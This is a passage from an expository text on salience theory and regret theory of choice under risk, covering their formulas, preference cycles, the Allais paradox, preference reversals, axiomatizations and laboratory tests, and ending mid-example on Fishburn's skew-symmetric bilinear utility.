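The distortion is proportionally strongest for unlikely states. Suppose a gamble has one salient state and all the others rank second. At δ = 0.7, a salient state with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 1.4%, about 40% more than its probability, but one with a probability of 90% gets a weight of only 93%. The theory therefore predicts that people will favor long shots with large prizes and be cautious when the loss stands out more than the win.

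Bordalo and colleagues tested this with 35 choices between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average payoff, whose lower payoff was always $20 less than the sure sum. When the sure sum is $100, their formula predicts that people will gamble if the chance of winning is below about 44%. When it is $20, the formula predicts that they will take the sure sum at every probability tested. At $20, no more than a quarter of subjects gambled at any probability. At $100, 58% gambled when the chance of winning was 1%, but only 40% did at 20% and 22% at 40%. These results are in the predicted direction, but most subjects took the $100 at both 20% and 40%, where the formula predicts gambling.

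### The three acts again

The acts A, B and C from regret theory also form a cycle here. This is how a local thinker with δ = 0.7 sees the choice between A and B:

| State | A | B | Salience rank | True probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 33% | 32% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 33% | 46% |

With these weights A is worth 21.4 to her and B 17.7, although each pays 20 on average. When she compares B with C, the most salient state is the one in which B pays 30 and C pays 10, so now B is worth 21.4. When she compares C with A, the same thing happens in C's favour. Leaving out a common factor, each comparison comes to

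20 − 10δ − 10δ²

which is 8.1 at δ = 0.7. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ordering alone is enough for this. It puts the gap of 20 first, and the other two states can then take away at most 20δ, which is less than 20 for any δ below 1.

Bordalo and colleagues would exempt these particular acts. They discuss two bets on one die that pay the same six amounts in a different order, and they assume that the local thinker would see, after a moment's thought, that the bets are equivalent. A, B and C are also rearrangements of one another. But the exemption no longer applies if one cent is added to one of A's payoffs and two cents to one of B's. No act is then a rearrangement of another, and the cycle remains.

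Ranks also cause trouble of their own. Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing, because the two halves share a rank. But if someone splits state 1 in half and adds a cent to B's payoff in one of the halves, the halves get different ranks and state 2 drops from third place to fourth. Its probability is now multiplied by δ⁴ instead of δ³, all for a cent. The paper therefore also offers a smooth version, in which the multiplier depends on a state's own salience:

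δ^(−σ(x, y))

The cycle still occurs in the smooth version, but the same δ distorts the weights much less. At δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1, state 3 gets a weight of 35% instead of 46%.

### Allais with one hat and with two

In Allais's first choice, between a sure $2,400 and the gamble, the most salient state is the one, with a probability of 1%, in which the gamble pays nothing. The state in which it pays $100 more, with a probability of 33%, comes second, and the rest cancels. The local thinker takes the safe option when

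0.01 × 2,400 > δ × 0.33 × 100

which means δ < 0.73. The reference value of 0.7 only just passes.

In the second choice, a 33% chance of $2,500 against a 34% chance of $2,400, nobody has told her how the two line up, and Bordalo and colleagues assume that she treats them as separate draws. The most salient state is now $2,500 against nothing, followed by nothing against $2,400, and then $2,500 against $2,400. The gamble's advantage is

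(0.33 × 0.66 × 2,500) − δ(0.67 × 0.34 × 2,400) + δ²(0.33 × 0.34 × 100)

which is positive for every δ and about 167 at δ = 0.7. She switches to the gamble, as most people do. The zero that frightened her in the first choice is now a possibility under both options, so the larger prize stands out instead.

If a single draw decides both options, she should choose the same way both times, as in regret theory. When Bordalo and colleagues presented the payoffs this way, 80% of their subjects did not switch, and most of those took the safe option twice. Only 9% showed Allais's pattern, and 11% switched in the opposite direction. When the two options were described as independent, 35% switched as predicted. Prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky give each probability a fixed weight, cannot explain the difference, since the probabilities are the same in both versions. Regret theory can, so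 the experiment doesn't favour salience over regret. However, *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports that aggregate choices respond to correlation in the opposite direction from what both theories predict.

Allais had another paradox, in which the probabilities of winning shrink together. Most people prefer a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, but they prefer a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. Independence forbids the switch, because the ratio of the two probabilities hasn't changed. If p is the probability of the smaller prize, the condition that Bordalo and colleagues derive for taking the safer bet simplifies to

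p ≥ 2 / (2 + δ)

At δ = 0.7 the threshold is 0.74, so the local thinker chooses the safer option at 90% and the riskier one at 0.2%. The order of salience is the same in both cases. The choice changes because attention can inflate the chance of the larger prize more when that chance is small.

### What a bet is worth on its own

The same threshold helps to explain preference reversal. Suppose a P-bet pays 10 with probability 0.8, a $-bet pays 20 with probability 0.4, and the two draws are independent. Since 0.8 is above 0.74, the local thinker chooses the P-bet. When choosing between them, she values the P-bet at 8.03 and the $-bet at 7.71.

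Now ask her to price each bet separately. Bordalo and colleagues suppose that she compares the bet with having nothing, so the only contrast is between the prize and zero, and winning gets too much weight:

- P-bet: 10 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 8.51
- $-bet: 20 × 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 9.76

Each bet pays 8 on average, and she prices both above that, but she overprices the $-bet more because its chance of winning is smaller. On this account, she uses the same mental operation to choose and to price, and her answers differ because she compares the bet with something different each time.

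If that is right, the reversal should disappear when people price the bets side by side. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16. Among the subjects who chose the P-bet, the average prices in isolation were $4.60 for the P-bet and $5.20 for the $-bet. With both bets in view, the averages were $4.30 and $4.10, so the P-bet was priced higher, consistent with the choice. Each subject priced each bet only once, so these results compare groups and don't show reversals by individuals. Both average prices for the P-bet also exceed $4, the most it can pay. A local thinker always values a bet between its lowest and highest payoffs, so misunderstanding or noise must account for part of these prices. The formula also predicts choosing the P-bet only if δ is below about 0.68, because the $-bet's expected payoff is about a dollar higher.

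A price can also mean the smallest sure sum she would accept in place of the bet. When the alternative is a sure 6 or 7, the possibility of ending up with nothing stands out, so she becomes cautious. At the reference values, she would exchange the P-bet for 7.37 and the $-bet for 6.36. These prices agree with her choice, so the reversal disappears. Bordalo and colleagues show that reversals can occur under this definition too, but only if the payoffs are small enough. For equal-average bets in which one prize is twice the other, their condition at δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 limits the smaller prize to about one cent.

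The two theories explain the classic reversal differently. The regret-averse gambler's reversal reflects a cycle in his direct choices. The local thinker usually has no such cycle among ordinary bets of this kind, and her reversal occurs because her valuation of a bet changes with the comparison. Bordalo and colleagues count this in their theory's favour, because Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that most reversals come from people asking more for the $-bet than they would accept in a direct choice.

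In salience theory, preferences can still cycle when one of the options is a sure sum. The example in their paper uses a 75% chance of 10, a 7.5% chance of 100 and a sure 4, with δ = 0.75. It doesn't work as printed, because the local thinker prefers the 75% chance of 10 to the sure 4. The example works with a sure 7 and θ = 2. The local thinker then prefers the 75% chance of 10 to the 7.5% chance of 100, the 7.5% chance of 100 to the sure 7, and the sure 7 to the 75% chance of 10.

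### Preferences over pairs of payoffs

Bordalo and colleagues left it to others to find the axioms. Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, starts from joint distributions. A joint distribution lists pairs of payoffs, one from each act, with the probability of each pair, so it records how the two acts line up as well as what each pays. The agent's preferences consist of the set of joint distributions for which she would take the first act. Three axioms apply to this set:

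- Completeness: for any joint distribution, she is willing to take the first act or the second.
- Independence: if she would take the first act in each of two joint distributions, and strictly prefers it in one of them, she strictly prefers it in any mixture of the two.
- Archimedean continuity: if she strictly prefers the first act in one joint distribution and would not take it in another, a mixture with enough of the former goes the first way, and a mixture with enough of the latter goes the second.

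Lanzani proves that the three axioms hold exactly when there is a skew-symmetric function φ such that she takes the first act whenever

Σ p(x, y) · φ(x, y) ≥ 0

Expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and transitivity distinguishes it from the other cases. The main conclusion of the published version, *Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023), is that transitivity is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that must be dropped to allow for agents who care about correlation.

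Salience theory can satisfy an independence axiom and still explain Allais's paradox because Lanzani's axiom mixes whole comparisons, not individual lotteries. Adding a state in which both acts pay $2,400 is a mixture of this kind, and it does not change the local thinker's choice. Drawing the two lotteries independently creates pairs of payoffs that were not in the original comparison, such as $2,500 against nothing. This gives a different joint distribution, and the axiom does not require the choice to stay the same.

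The smooth version of salience theory satisfies all three axioms, but the rank-based version does not, because mixing in new pairs of payoffs can change the ranks of the old ones.

Two further axioms correspond to the main properties of the salience function. For ordering, take four payoffs from high to low, say 40, 30, 20 and 10, and four equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
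|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Second act | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Both acts have the same distribution, so an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent. Lanzani's ordering axiom requires the agent to like the first act at least as much, because it pays 30 more in one state and at most 20 less in any other. A strict version of the axiom is incompatible with expected utility. If the two middle payoffs are equal, as in 30, 20, 20 and 10, the table compares A with B and adds a state in which both pay 20. The strict axiom therefore produces the cycle directly.

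Suppose one act pays 10 if a coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails, while another pays 0 on heads and 30 on tails. Diminishing sensitivity requires the agent to like the first act at least as much, since it is ahead by 10 when the payoffs are low and behind by 10 when they are high. For an expected-utility maximizer, this is risk aversion over gains. Salience theory's departure from expected utility therefore comes from ordering, which, according to Lanzani, also takes it outside prospect theory.

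Lanzani's link between this axiom and the salience function assumes that v is linear. Songyu He (2024), in *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, objects that an agent with linear v would always take a 25% chance of $300 over a 75% chance of $100 when the two depend on the same match, however cautious people are in practice. His axioms allow any increasing v. They compare one big jump with a ladder of small steps covering the same distance, such as 0 to 30 against 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30. With equal probabilities, the jump and the ladder cancel under expected utility, whatever the shape of v, so any preference for the jump must come from salience. The axioms require that this preference has a limit however fine the steps, that it doesn't weaken as the ladder gets longer at the top, and that it is at least as strong for a suitable ladder of the same length lower down.

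### Each theory inside the other

Herweg and Müller prove that the original form of regret theory is a special case of salience theory, and that salience theory is a special case of the general form of regret theory. They use a broad version of salience theory, with any increasing function f to turn salience into a positive multiplier. The score for a pair of payoffs is then

Ψ(x, y) = f(σ(x, y)) · [v(x) − v(y)]

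To fit general regret theory, Ψ has to be skew-symmetric, rise with the payoff received and satisfy regret aversion. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of the bracket and leaves σ alone, so Ψ is skew-symmetric. Improving the better payoff widens the gap, which by ordering raises both factors, and the other cases are similar. For regret aversion, take x > y > z and split the large gap in two:

Ψ(x, z) = f(σ(x, z)) · [v(x) − v(y)] + f(σ(x, z)) · [v(y) − v(z)]

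By the ordering property, the pair x and z is more salient than either of the narrower pairs. Replacing the shared multiplier with each gap's own multiplier therefore shrinks both terms, and their sum becomes Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). The large gap thus scores more than the two small gaps combined, as regret aversion requires.

For the other theorem, start from the original regret formula Q(c(x) − c(y)) and write d for the size of the gap in choiceless utility. Let v be c, shifted so that v(0) = 0, let the salience of a pair be d, and let the multiplier be

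f(d) = Q(d) / d

Multiplying f by the difference in v gives back Q(c(x) − c(y)). The multiplier increases with salience, as required, because a convex curve that starts from zero has a rising average slope. Ordering holds because a wider pair of payoffs has a larger gap. Diminishing sensitivity requires the extra assumption that c flattens out as gains and losses grow.

Both inclusions are strict. Take the smooth version with the salience function above and v(x) = x. Receiving 5 instead of −5 gets the same score as receiving 6 instead of −4, because the gap and the total size of the payoffs are the same. To match this across all such pairs in the original regret formula, c must be a straight line. But receiving 20 instead of 10 scores less than receiving 10 instead of 0, which requires c to flatten out, so no c can match both. If v has the usual shape, flattening for both gains and losses,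 salience theory requires a given gap between two gains to count for less as the gains get larger. General regret theory doesn't require this, so it is broader than salience theory.

Herweg and Müller point out that the theorems don't cover the rank-based version. In that version, the score of a payoff pair depends on all the other pairs in the problem, so no single Ψ fits every choice.

### A mistake or a preference

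The gambler who squares his gaps scores A against B as 400 − 100 − 100. This is also 20 × 20 − 10 × 10 − 10 × 10, which describes a local thinker who values money at face value and weights each state in proportion to its gap. She gives state 3 a weight of one half and the other two states a quarter each. The gambler gives every state a weight of one third but counts a gap of 20 four times as much as a gap of 10. They always make the same choice between two acts, so they differ only in whether a larger gap changes the state's weight or the value placed on the gap.

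Herweg and Müller describe the difference as one of perception. In their account, the regret-averse agent sees the probabilities correctly, while salience distorts the local thinker's perception of them without her knowing it. Bordalo and colleagues add that her weights are not beliefs. She may know that state 3 has a probability of one third and still let that state determine her choice.

That makes it easier to call her irrational. Her own values and beliefs make A, B and C equally good, so they don't explain her preferences among them. An adviser who got her to weight each state by its probability would help her get what she wants, and she would then maximize expected utility. If the regret the gambler expects is real, he has no such error to correct. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that δ may reflect mental load or "simply intelligence", so a cleverer local thinker should come closer to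 maximizing expected utility. That gives no reason to expect the same of a cleverer gambler who feels regret.

Lanzani concludes that choices alone barely distinguish the theories, although the theories have very different implications for people's welfare, and recommends adding evidence from the brain. A cheaper method is to show people where their choices conflict with axioms they want to follow, and ask what they want to do about it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck paid subjects to say which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider wherever the two conflicted. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit.

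Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also let subjects revise conflicting answers and got a different result. Among the patterns with a clear interpretation, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify almost half of their subjects. Of these, 24% behaved like expected-utility maximizers, 24% made occasional mistakes and 52% rejected the axioms as a standard for their own choices. This last group looks more like the gambler than the local thinker, but standing by a choice doesn't prove that regret is the reason for it, because the contrast that first caught someone's attention may catch it again when she reconsiders.

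## Laboratory tests of regret and salience theory

Regret theory and salience theory make two predictions that experimenters can test without knowing anyone's utility function. The way the payoffs of two acts line up should affect people's choices, and any cycles in those choices should run in the same direction. Early experiments seemed to confirm both predictions, but later ones, with better controls, mostly haven't.

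### Cycles in direct choices

By the late 1980s, economists had found ways to explain preference reversals without giving up transitivity. Many experiments used the same random-offer rule as Lichtenstein and Slovic to get honest selling prices. Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that the rule guarantees honest prices only from people whose preferences satisfy independence. Holt had pointed out a year earlier that experimenters usually pay for one task picked at random, so a subject might treat the whole session as a single lottery. In either case, a person with transitive preferences could appear to reverse them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden therefore used only choices, not prices, in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991). They reasoned that if reversals come from cyclic preferences, the cycles should also appear in choices alone.

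Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, gives an example of their tasks. One draw decides the payoffs, and the subject chooses between two of the three options at a time:

| Share of cases | P-bet | $-bet | Sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| 30% | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Regret theory allows the cycle P-bet ≻ $-bet ≻ 4 ≻ P-bet, which matches the usual preference reversal, and rules out the reverse cycle. The reverse cycle would require negative scores for taking the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over 4, and 4 over the P-bet. In the sum of these scores, the first row contributes Ψ(18, 4) − Ψ(18, 8) − Ψ(8, 4), the second contributes Ψ(8, 0) − Ψ(8, 4) − Ψ(4, 0), and the third contributes nothing. Regret aversion makes the first two contributions positive, so the three scores can't all be negative.

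Loomes and two colleagues found systematic violations of transitivity in the predicted direction, as they had reported in 1989. Holt's argument can't explain the direction. If the experimenter pays for one of the three choices at random, both cycles give the subject a one-third chance of each option, so someone who treats the session as a single lottery has no reason to favour either cycle.

However, error can also produce a one-sided pattern. Suppose everyone truly ranks the P-bet first, the $-bet second and the sure 4 last, but picks the wrong option one time in ten. The predicted cycle requires one mistake, choosing the sure 4 over the P-bet, and occurs 8.1% of the time, while the reverse cycle requires two mistakes and occurs 0.9% of the time. Loewenfeld recounts that later studies attributed the early cycles to noise.

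Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested how many reversals such cycles could explain in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They used the kind of question that nobody had put to Lichtenstein's student. Alongside each pair of bets they offered a sure sum, and subjects chose between it and each bet. They then looked at people who had chosen the P-bet but priced the $-bet above the sure sum and the P-bet below it. Two further choices show where each of these reversals came from:

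| Choice between $-bet and sure sum | Choice between P-bet and sure sum | Source of the reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | sure sum | a cycle in the choices | 10% |
| sure sum | sure sum | too high a price for the $-bet | 66% |
| $-bet | P-bet | too low a price for the P-bet | 6% |
| sure sum | P-bet | both prices wrong | 18% |

So nine in ten reversals came from prices that contradicted the same person's choices. Loomes and colleagues point out that the payoffs of these bets lined up in the same way as in their own design, so the test wasn't unfair to regret theory. The two findings are compatible because some people may have cyclic preferences, even though such people can't account for most reversals.

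### One event in two columns

Other early tests kept each bet's payoffs and probabilities the same and changed only how the bets lined up. Loewenfeld takes an example from *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects* (Starmer and Sugden, 1993). One bet pays 11 with probability 45%, and the other pays 7 with probability 55%. The experimenter can draw the choice in several ways, with each column standing for one event:

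| Display | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 45%: 11 or 0 | 55%: 0 or 7 | |
| Aligned | 45%: 11 or 7 | 10%: 0 or 7 | 45%: 0 or 0 |
| Opposed, with one event split | 45%: 11 or 0 | 45%: 0 or 7 | 10%: 0 or 7 |

Both theories predict that the opposed arrangement will favor the 11-bet, because 11 is paired with zero only in that arrangement. Early experiments found shifts of this kind. But the prize of 7 fills one column in the opposed arrangement and two in the other. Anyone who gives extra weight to a prize that appears twice will move toward the 7-bet when 7 fills two columns, for reasons unrelated to regret.

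The third display separates the two explanations. It describes the same choice as the first, so neither regret theory nor the smooth version of salience theory allows people to choose differently in the two displays. If they do, the difference is an event-splitting effect, a change in choice caused only by showing one event as two with the same payoffs. Each prize appears as many times in the third display as in the second, so a difference in choices between those two reflects correlation.

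With controls of this kind, Starmer and Sugden found strong event-splitting effects, while the correlation effect shrank and lost statistical significance. Humphrey (1995) also found no correlation effect once he had controlled for splitting. Still, Starmer and Sugden saw "a clear tendency" toward a correlation effect in their data and thought it might be more apparent in other problems.

That caution was justified, because this experiment can miss regret aversion. A gambler who squares the gaps between payoffs is regret-averse under the theory, but he takes the 11-bet both when the bets are opposed (54.5 to 27.0) and when they are aligned (7.2 to 4.9). Since his choice doesn't change, the experiment would record no effect.

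### Choices fitted to the subject

The three-option task has the same weakness. The gambler who squares his gaps prefers the $-bet in that table to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the sure 4, so his preferences there are transitive. They would cycle only with other numbers, and another regret-averse person might need a different set.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, fitted the numbers to each person. They began with the method that Bleichrodt and colleagues had used on their 82 students, and found six sums for each of 54 students in Rotterdam, x₀ to x₅, separated by steps that the student valued equally. They then used these sums to build 14 sets of three acts, such as this one with equally likely states:

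| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

A leads B by two steps in the first state and trails it by one step in each of the others. Likewise, B leads C by two steps in the second state and C leads A by two steps in the third, and each trails by one step in the remaining states. Anyone who gives a two-step gap more than twice the weight of a one-step gap should therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, however they value money.

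Few of the students' choices formed cycles, and Baillon and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that those few were random errors. The result is more striking because, as Loewenfeld notes, most of the students had been measured as regret-averse, and the chance of detecting the predicted cycles was near 100% in simulations.

The measurements may instead be flawed. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so a student who notices this can get better bets later by overstating an early answer. Loewenfeld points out that such answers can look like regret aversion. This would weaken the test, and also some of the best evidence that people are regret-averse, since the earlier study measured regret in the same way.

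Baillon and colleagues concluded that a realistic theory can keep transitivity. Prospect theory, which is transitive, predicted their subjects' choices significantly better than the intransitive models. In prospect theory, the weight of a payoff can depend on the other payoffs of the same act, but not on those of the competing act.

### The same payoffs in a different order

The acts A, B and C of the earlier sections, which paid 10, 20 and 30 in different orders, suggest a simpler test. They differ only in how they line up, so it is enough to ask people to choose between two of them. Moritz Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng did this in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, which appeared in the *International Economic Review* in 2026. One of their tasks, with equally likely states, was:

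| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-lead act | 73 | 64 | 20 |
| Frequent-lead act | 20 | 73 | 64 |

The big-lead act is ahead by 53 in one state and behind by 9 and 44 in the others. An expected-utility maximizer is indifferent, so a group of them should split evenly if they break ties at random. The regret-averse gambler and the local thinker both take the big-lead act, for the same reasons they prefer A to B. Any sensitivity to correlation will show in this choice, because a liking for one bet's prizes or odds can't override it.

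The version in Loewenfeld's thesis covers a laboratory experiment with students in Beijing and two online experiments with more varied subjects, 901 people in all after exclusions. In the standard display, which places payoffs from the same state in the same column, the results were:

| Experiment | Subjects | Choices of the big-lead act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, March 2021 | 289 | 48.1% |
| Online, June 2022 | 145 | 45.1% |
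| Online, December 2022 | 158 | 39.0% |

Both theories predict a share above 50%. All three observed shares are below 50%, and the two online results are clearly significant. Participants modestly favored the act that gives the better outcome more often.

People who are indifferent between two acts might follow a faint whim, so Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested whether subjects would give up money to follow the lean toward frequent leads. In the last experiment, they added 1, 3 or 9 to every payoff of one act (at most about 18% of its average payoff), so that act offered a clearly better distribution of payoffs. Subjects in the standard display chose the worse act 15.2% of the time when the frequent-lead act was better and 27.1% of the time when the big-lead act was better. Most people took the extra money, but the lean toward frequent leads was strong enough that some gave it up.

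The remaining 309 subjects in that experiment saw altered displays, which separate two reasons for comparing payoffs. In one display, the columns looked the same as before, but the payoffs in a column no longer occurred together, and the two acts always paid the same. Only the layout could then encourage a comparison, and subjects chose the apparent big-lead act 46.1% of the time. In the other display, each column showed two equal payoffs that belonged to different states, so subjects who wanted to know what they might miss had to search across columns. They chose the big-lead act 43.3% of the time. Both shares are significantly below half, but they don't differ significantly. Some of the effect therefore comes from the layout, but some people also seem to care enough about which payoffs occur together to search for them.

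Loewenfeld and Zheng also sorted the subjects of this last experiment by their patterns of choice:

| Pattern | All displays | Standard display |
|---|---|---|
| No sensitivity to correlation | 49% | 34% |
| Strong lean toward frequent leads | 17% | 19% |
| Weak lean toward frequent leads | 21% | 32% |
| Apparently random | 13% | 16% |

The largest group, only a third of the people who saw the standard display, behaved almost exactly as expected utility theory requires. The group with the strong lean chose the frequent-lead act about two-thirds of the time even when it was the worse one. None of the four groups fitted regret or salience theory. When Loewenfeld and Zheng allowed seven groups, one with a moderate lean toward big leads emerged, containing 1.4% of the subjects.

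People who favour frequent leads also violate transitivity. In the regret formula, their Q flattens as the gap grows. If Q is the square root of the gap, a gap of 20 scores 4.5, while two gaps of 10 score 6.3 together. Such a person prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B, which is the reverse of the cycle in the earlier sections.

### Allais and Mao with the columns held fixed

Allais problems had seemed to strongly support salience theory, because Bordalo and colleagues found the Allais pattern mainly with independent draws. But showing independent draws takes an extra column, as in the example with prizes of 11 and 7. The riskier option's top prize and the safer option's zero each appear twice, which makes the riskier option look better even if salience has no effect.

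Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, gave 296 students in Beijing three Allais problems. About half saw displays whose columns changed with the correlation, as in the earlier studies. The others always saw five columns, in which each payoff kept the same set of probabilities. Comparing the groups gives separate estimates of how much each factor raised the share of people showing the Allais pattern, after subtracting those who switched the opposite way:

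| Problem | Independent draws, columns held fixed | Additional effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 125 or 120 | +11 points | +35 points |
| 95 or 76 | −1 point | +26 points |
| 145 or 104 | −14 points | +42 points |
| All three together | −1 point | +34 points |

The effect predicted by salience theory remains statistically significant in the first problem, a smaller-scale version of the earlier example with $2,500 and $2,400. It does not appear in the second problem, and in the third there is a significant effect in the opposite direction. Splitting substantially raises the share in all three problems.

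The other setting was Mao pairs, which are two lotteries with the same average and variance but opposite skew. The first lottery might pay 135 with probability 64% and 60 otherwise, and the second 81 with probability 64% and 156 otherwise. Both average 108, but the second's high prize is less likely. Salience theory predicts that more people will choose the second when its 156 coincides with the first's 60. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had reported a shift of about 13 percentage points in this direction for similar pairs.

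Loewenfeld and Zheng could not reproduce the original shift. Even with the original kind of display, the share taking the second lottery fell from 56% to 42% instead of rising. With the columns held fixed, it went from 53% to 51%, not a significant change. This is weaker evidence about splitting than the Allais results, because the effect to be explained never appeared. In 2021, Ostermair did reproduce the shift, as did Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster themselves. But after controlling for splitting, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found no consistent correlation effect, and Ostermair found one that contradicts both theories.

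### Testing the axioms

The dissertation chapter *An Axiomatic Test for Salience and Regret Theory* tested the axioms directly on 800 people recruited online and analysed the 516 who passed two checks for understanding.

His test of regret theory uses a surprising consequence of the original formula. Take two equally likely states. One option pays $22 in the first and $5 in the second, while the other pays $X in the first and $0.50 in the second. The subject should take the second option when

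Q(c(X) − c(22)) > Q(c(5) − c(0.5))

Because Q is strictly increasing, we can remove it from both sides to get c(X) + c(0.5) > c(22) + c(5). Swapping the second option's payoffs between the two states gives the same condition. With only two equally likely states, a person who feels regret should therefore ignore the correlation between the options' payoffs, just as an expected-utility maximizer does.

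He varied X and recorded where each subject switched from one option to the other. In two such pairs of tasks, 28% and 33% of subjects switched at the same point both times, compared with the 11% expected from arbitrary answers. On average the switching points differed by only 37 cents in one pair and 10 cents in the other. He counts this as support for regret theory at the level of averages, but it supports expected utility theory equally well.

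Every task had four equally likely states, but in the first two pairs the options paid the same in two of them. In a third pair, rearranging the payoffs made the options differ in all four states, so the switching points could differ under regret theory. They differed for 72.5% of subjects. However, they also differed for 72% and 67% of subjects in the first two pairs, where regret theory implies they should be the same, so much of this apparent sensitivity to correlation could be noise.

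To test salience theory, He had subjects choose between two options. For instance, the first might pay $30 more than the second in one state, while the second paid more by a few dollars or less in each of the other four. He raised the probability of the single state until the subject switched to the first option. By comparing the switching points across related tasks, he could cancel out the subject's utility function and see whether large contrasts got extra weight.

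On average, subjects' answers were consistent with each of the three salience axioms, but the individual results were weaker. Between 56% and 61% of subjects satisfied each axiom, compared with about 54% expected from arbitrary answers. About 23% satisfied all three, compared with about 14% expected from arbitrary answers.

### What defenders can reply

The chapter by He also contains the best reply to the event-splitting studies. Humphrey suggested in 2001 that people like an option that is ahead in many columns. If so, keeping the total number of columns fixed may not be enough to control for event splitting. When Loewenfeld and Zheng drew the opposed version of the Mao pair in three columns, the lottery paying 135 or 60 was ahead in two of them. In the aligned version, the lottery paying 81 or 156 was ahead in two. This preference would therefore push people in the opposite direction from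 salience, and the two effects might cancel out. The same thing could happen in the Allais problems, where the safer option is ahead in one column when a single draw decides both options and in two when the draws are independent.

He tried to keep the balance of leads similar across the tasks he compared and found average effects in the predicted direction, which deserves some weight. His lopsided range of probabilities can bias careless answers toward the prediction, but trimming its ends gave similar results.

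The reply works less well for the same-payoff task. A preference for many leads would explain why people took the frequent-lead act, but it would have to outweigh salience in most of the people who leaned either way. If people count leads and ignore their size, they do the opposite of what both theories assume.

Defenders of salience theory can also point out that Bordalo and colleagues exempted acts that are rearrangements of each other, because people would soon see they are equivalent. This exemption could explain an even split but not a lean the other way. It also doesn't cover the tasks in which one act paid a little more, where the lean persisted.

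Loewenfeld and Zheng told subjects the outcome immediately after some choices, to test a version of one possible defense of regret theory, that people fear regret only when they expect to find out what they missed. In the laboratory, the share taking the big-lead act was 47.8% with immediate feedback and 48.4% without. Subjects knew that they would eventually learn the outcome of the task that determined their pay, so the comparison shows only that the timing made no difference. Small stakes are also a weak defense, because Bikhchandani and Segal expected regret cycles to be most plausible over small sums.

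### Description and rationality

The main problem with both theories as descriptions of how people choose is their assumption that one large gap outweighs the smaller gaps that add up to it. Both theories' explanations of the Allais pattern depend on this assumption, as does regret theory's explanation of preference reversals. The most direct test found almost nobody who consistently behaves this way. The main recent evidence for the assumption comes from the averages reported by He.

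More of salience theory's account of preference reversals still holds, because it relies on people overpricing $-bets, which caused most of the reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman examined. The general form of regret theory also still holds. It can describe the minority who favour the option that more often gives the better outcome if Q flattens instead of steepening, but that change reverses the predictions that made the theory attractive.

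These tests don't show whether it is rational to act on regret. Loomes and Sugden's argument that it can be doesn't depend on how many people feel regret. Even if half the subjects had produced the predicted cycles, a critic could still have called them irrational. Expected utility theory also fails to describe many people's choices, but its defenders don't abandon it as a standard for that reason.

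The experiments do bear on how much behaviour Loomes and Sugden's argument can justify. If few people feel regret that grows faster than the gap between the payoff they received and the one they missed, the argument justifies few of the cycles and switches that regret theory was meant to explain. It also does not justify a choice that changes when one column of the payoff table is split into two, because the person would miss out on exactly the same payoffs either way.

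## Skew-symmetric utility and choosing by lottery

The regret-averse gambler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he must choose among all three acts at once, he has no obvious choice, because whichever act he takes, he prefers another. Peter Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982) introduced a theory in which such an agent can still have a best choice if it may leave part of the decision to chance. Developers now use the theory's mathematics to train language models.

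### Scores for pairs of lotteries

Expected utility theory gives every lottery a number of its own. Fishburn's theory gives a number φ(p, q) to every pair of lotteries, and the agent prefers p to q exactly when that number is positive. The theory's name, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, describes the two properties of φ:

- Skew-symmetry: φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), as with the regret function.
- Bilinearity: φ is linear in each argument. For example, the score of a coin flip between p and r against q is the average of φ(p, q) and φ(r, q).

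The values of φ for sure outcomes therefore fix all the others:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y)

where the sum runs over every pair of outcomes. If φ(x, y) is the regret function Ψ(x, y), this is the regret formula for two bets that depend on separate draws. SSB utility and regret theory therefore coincide when the options are statistically independent, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) note in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

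Cycles can occur even among independent bets. Suppose a gambler cares only about which of two bets pays more, and not by how much, so that φ(x, y) is 1 when x is larger and −1 when it is smaller. Each of these bets pays one of three equally likely sums:

- X: 2, 4 or 9
- Y: 1, 6 or 8
- Z: 3, 5 or 7

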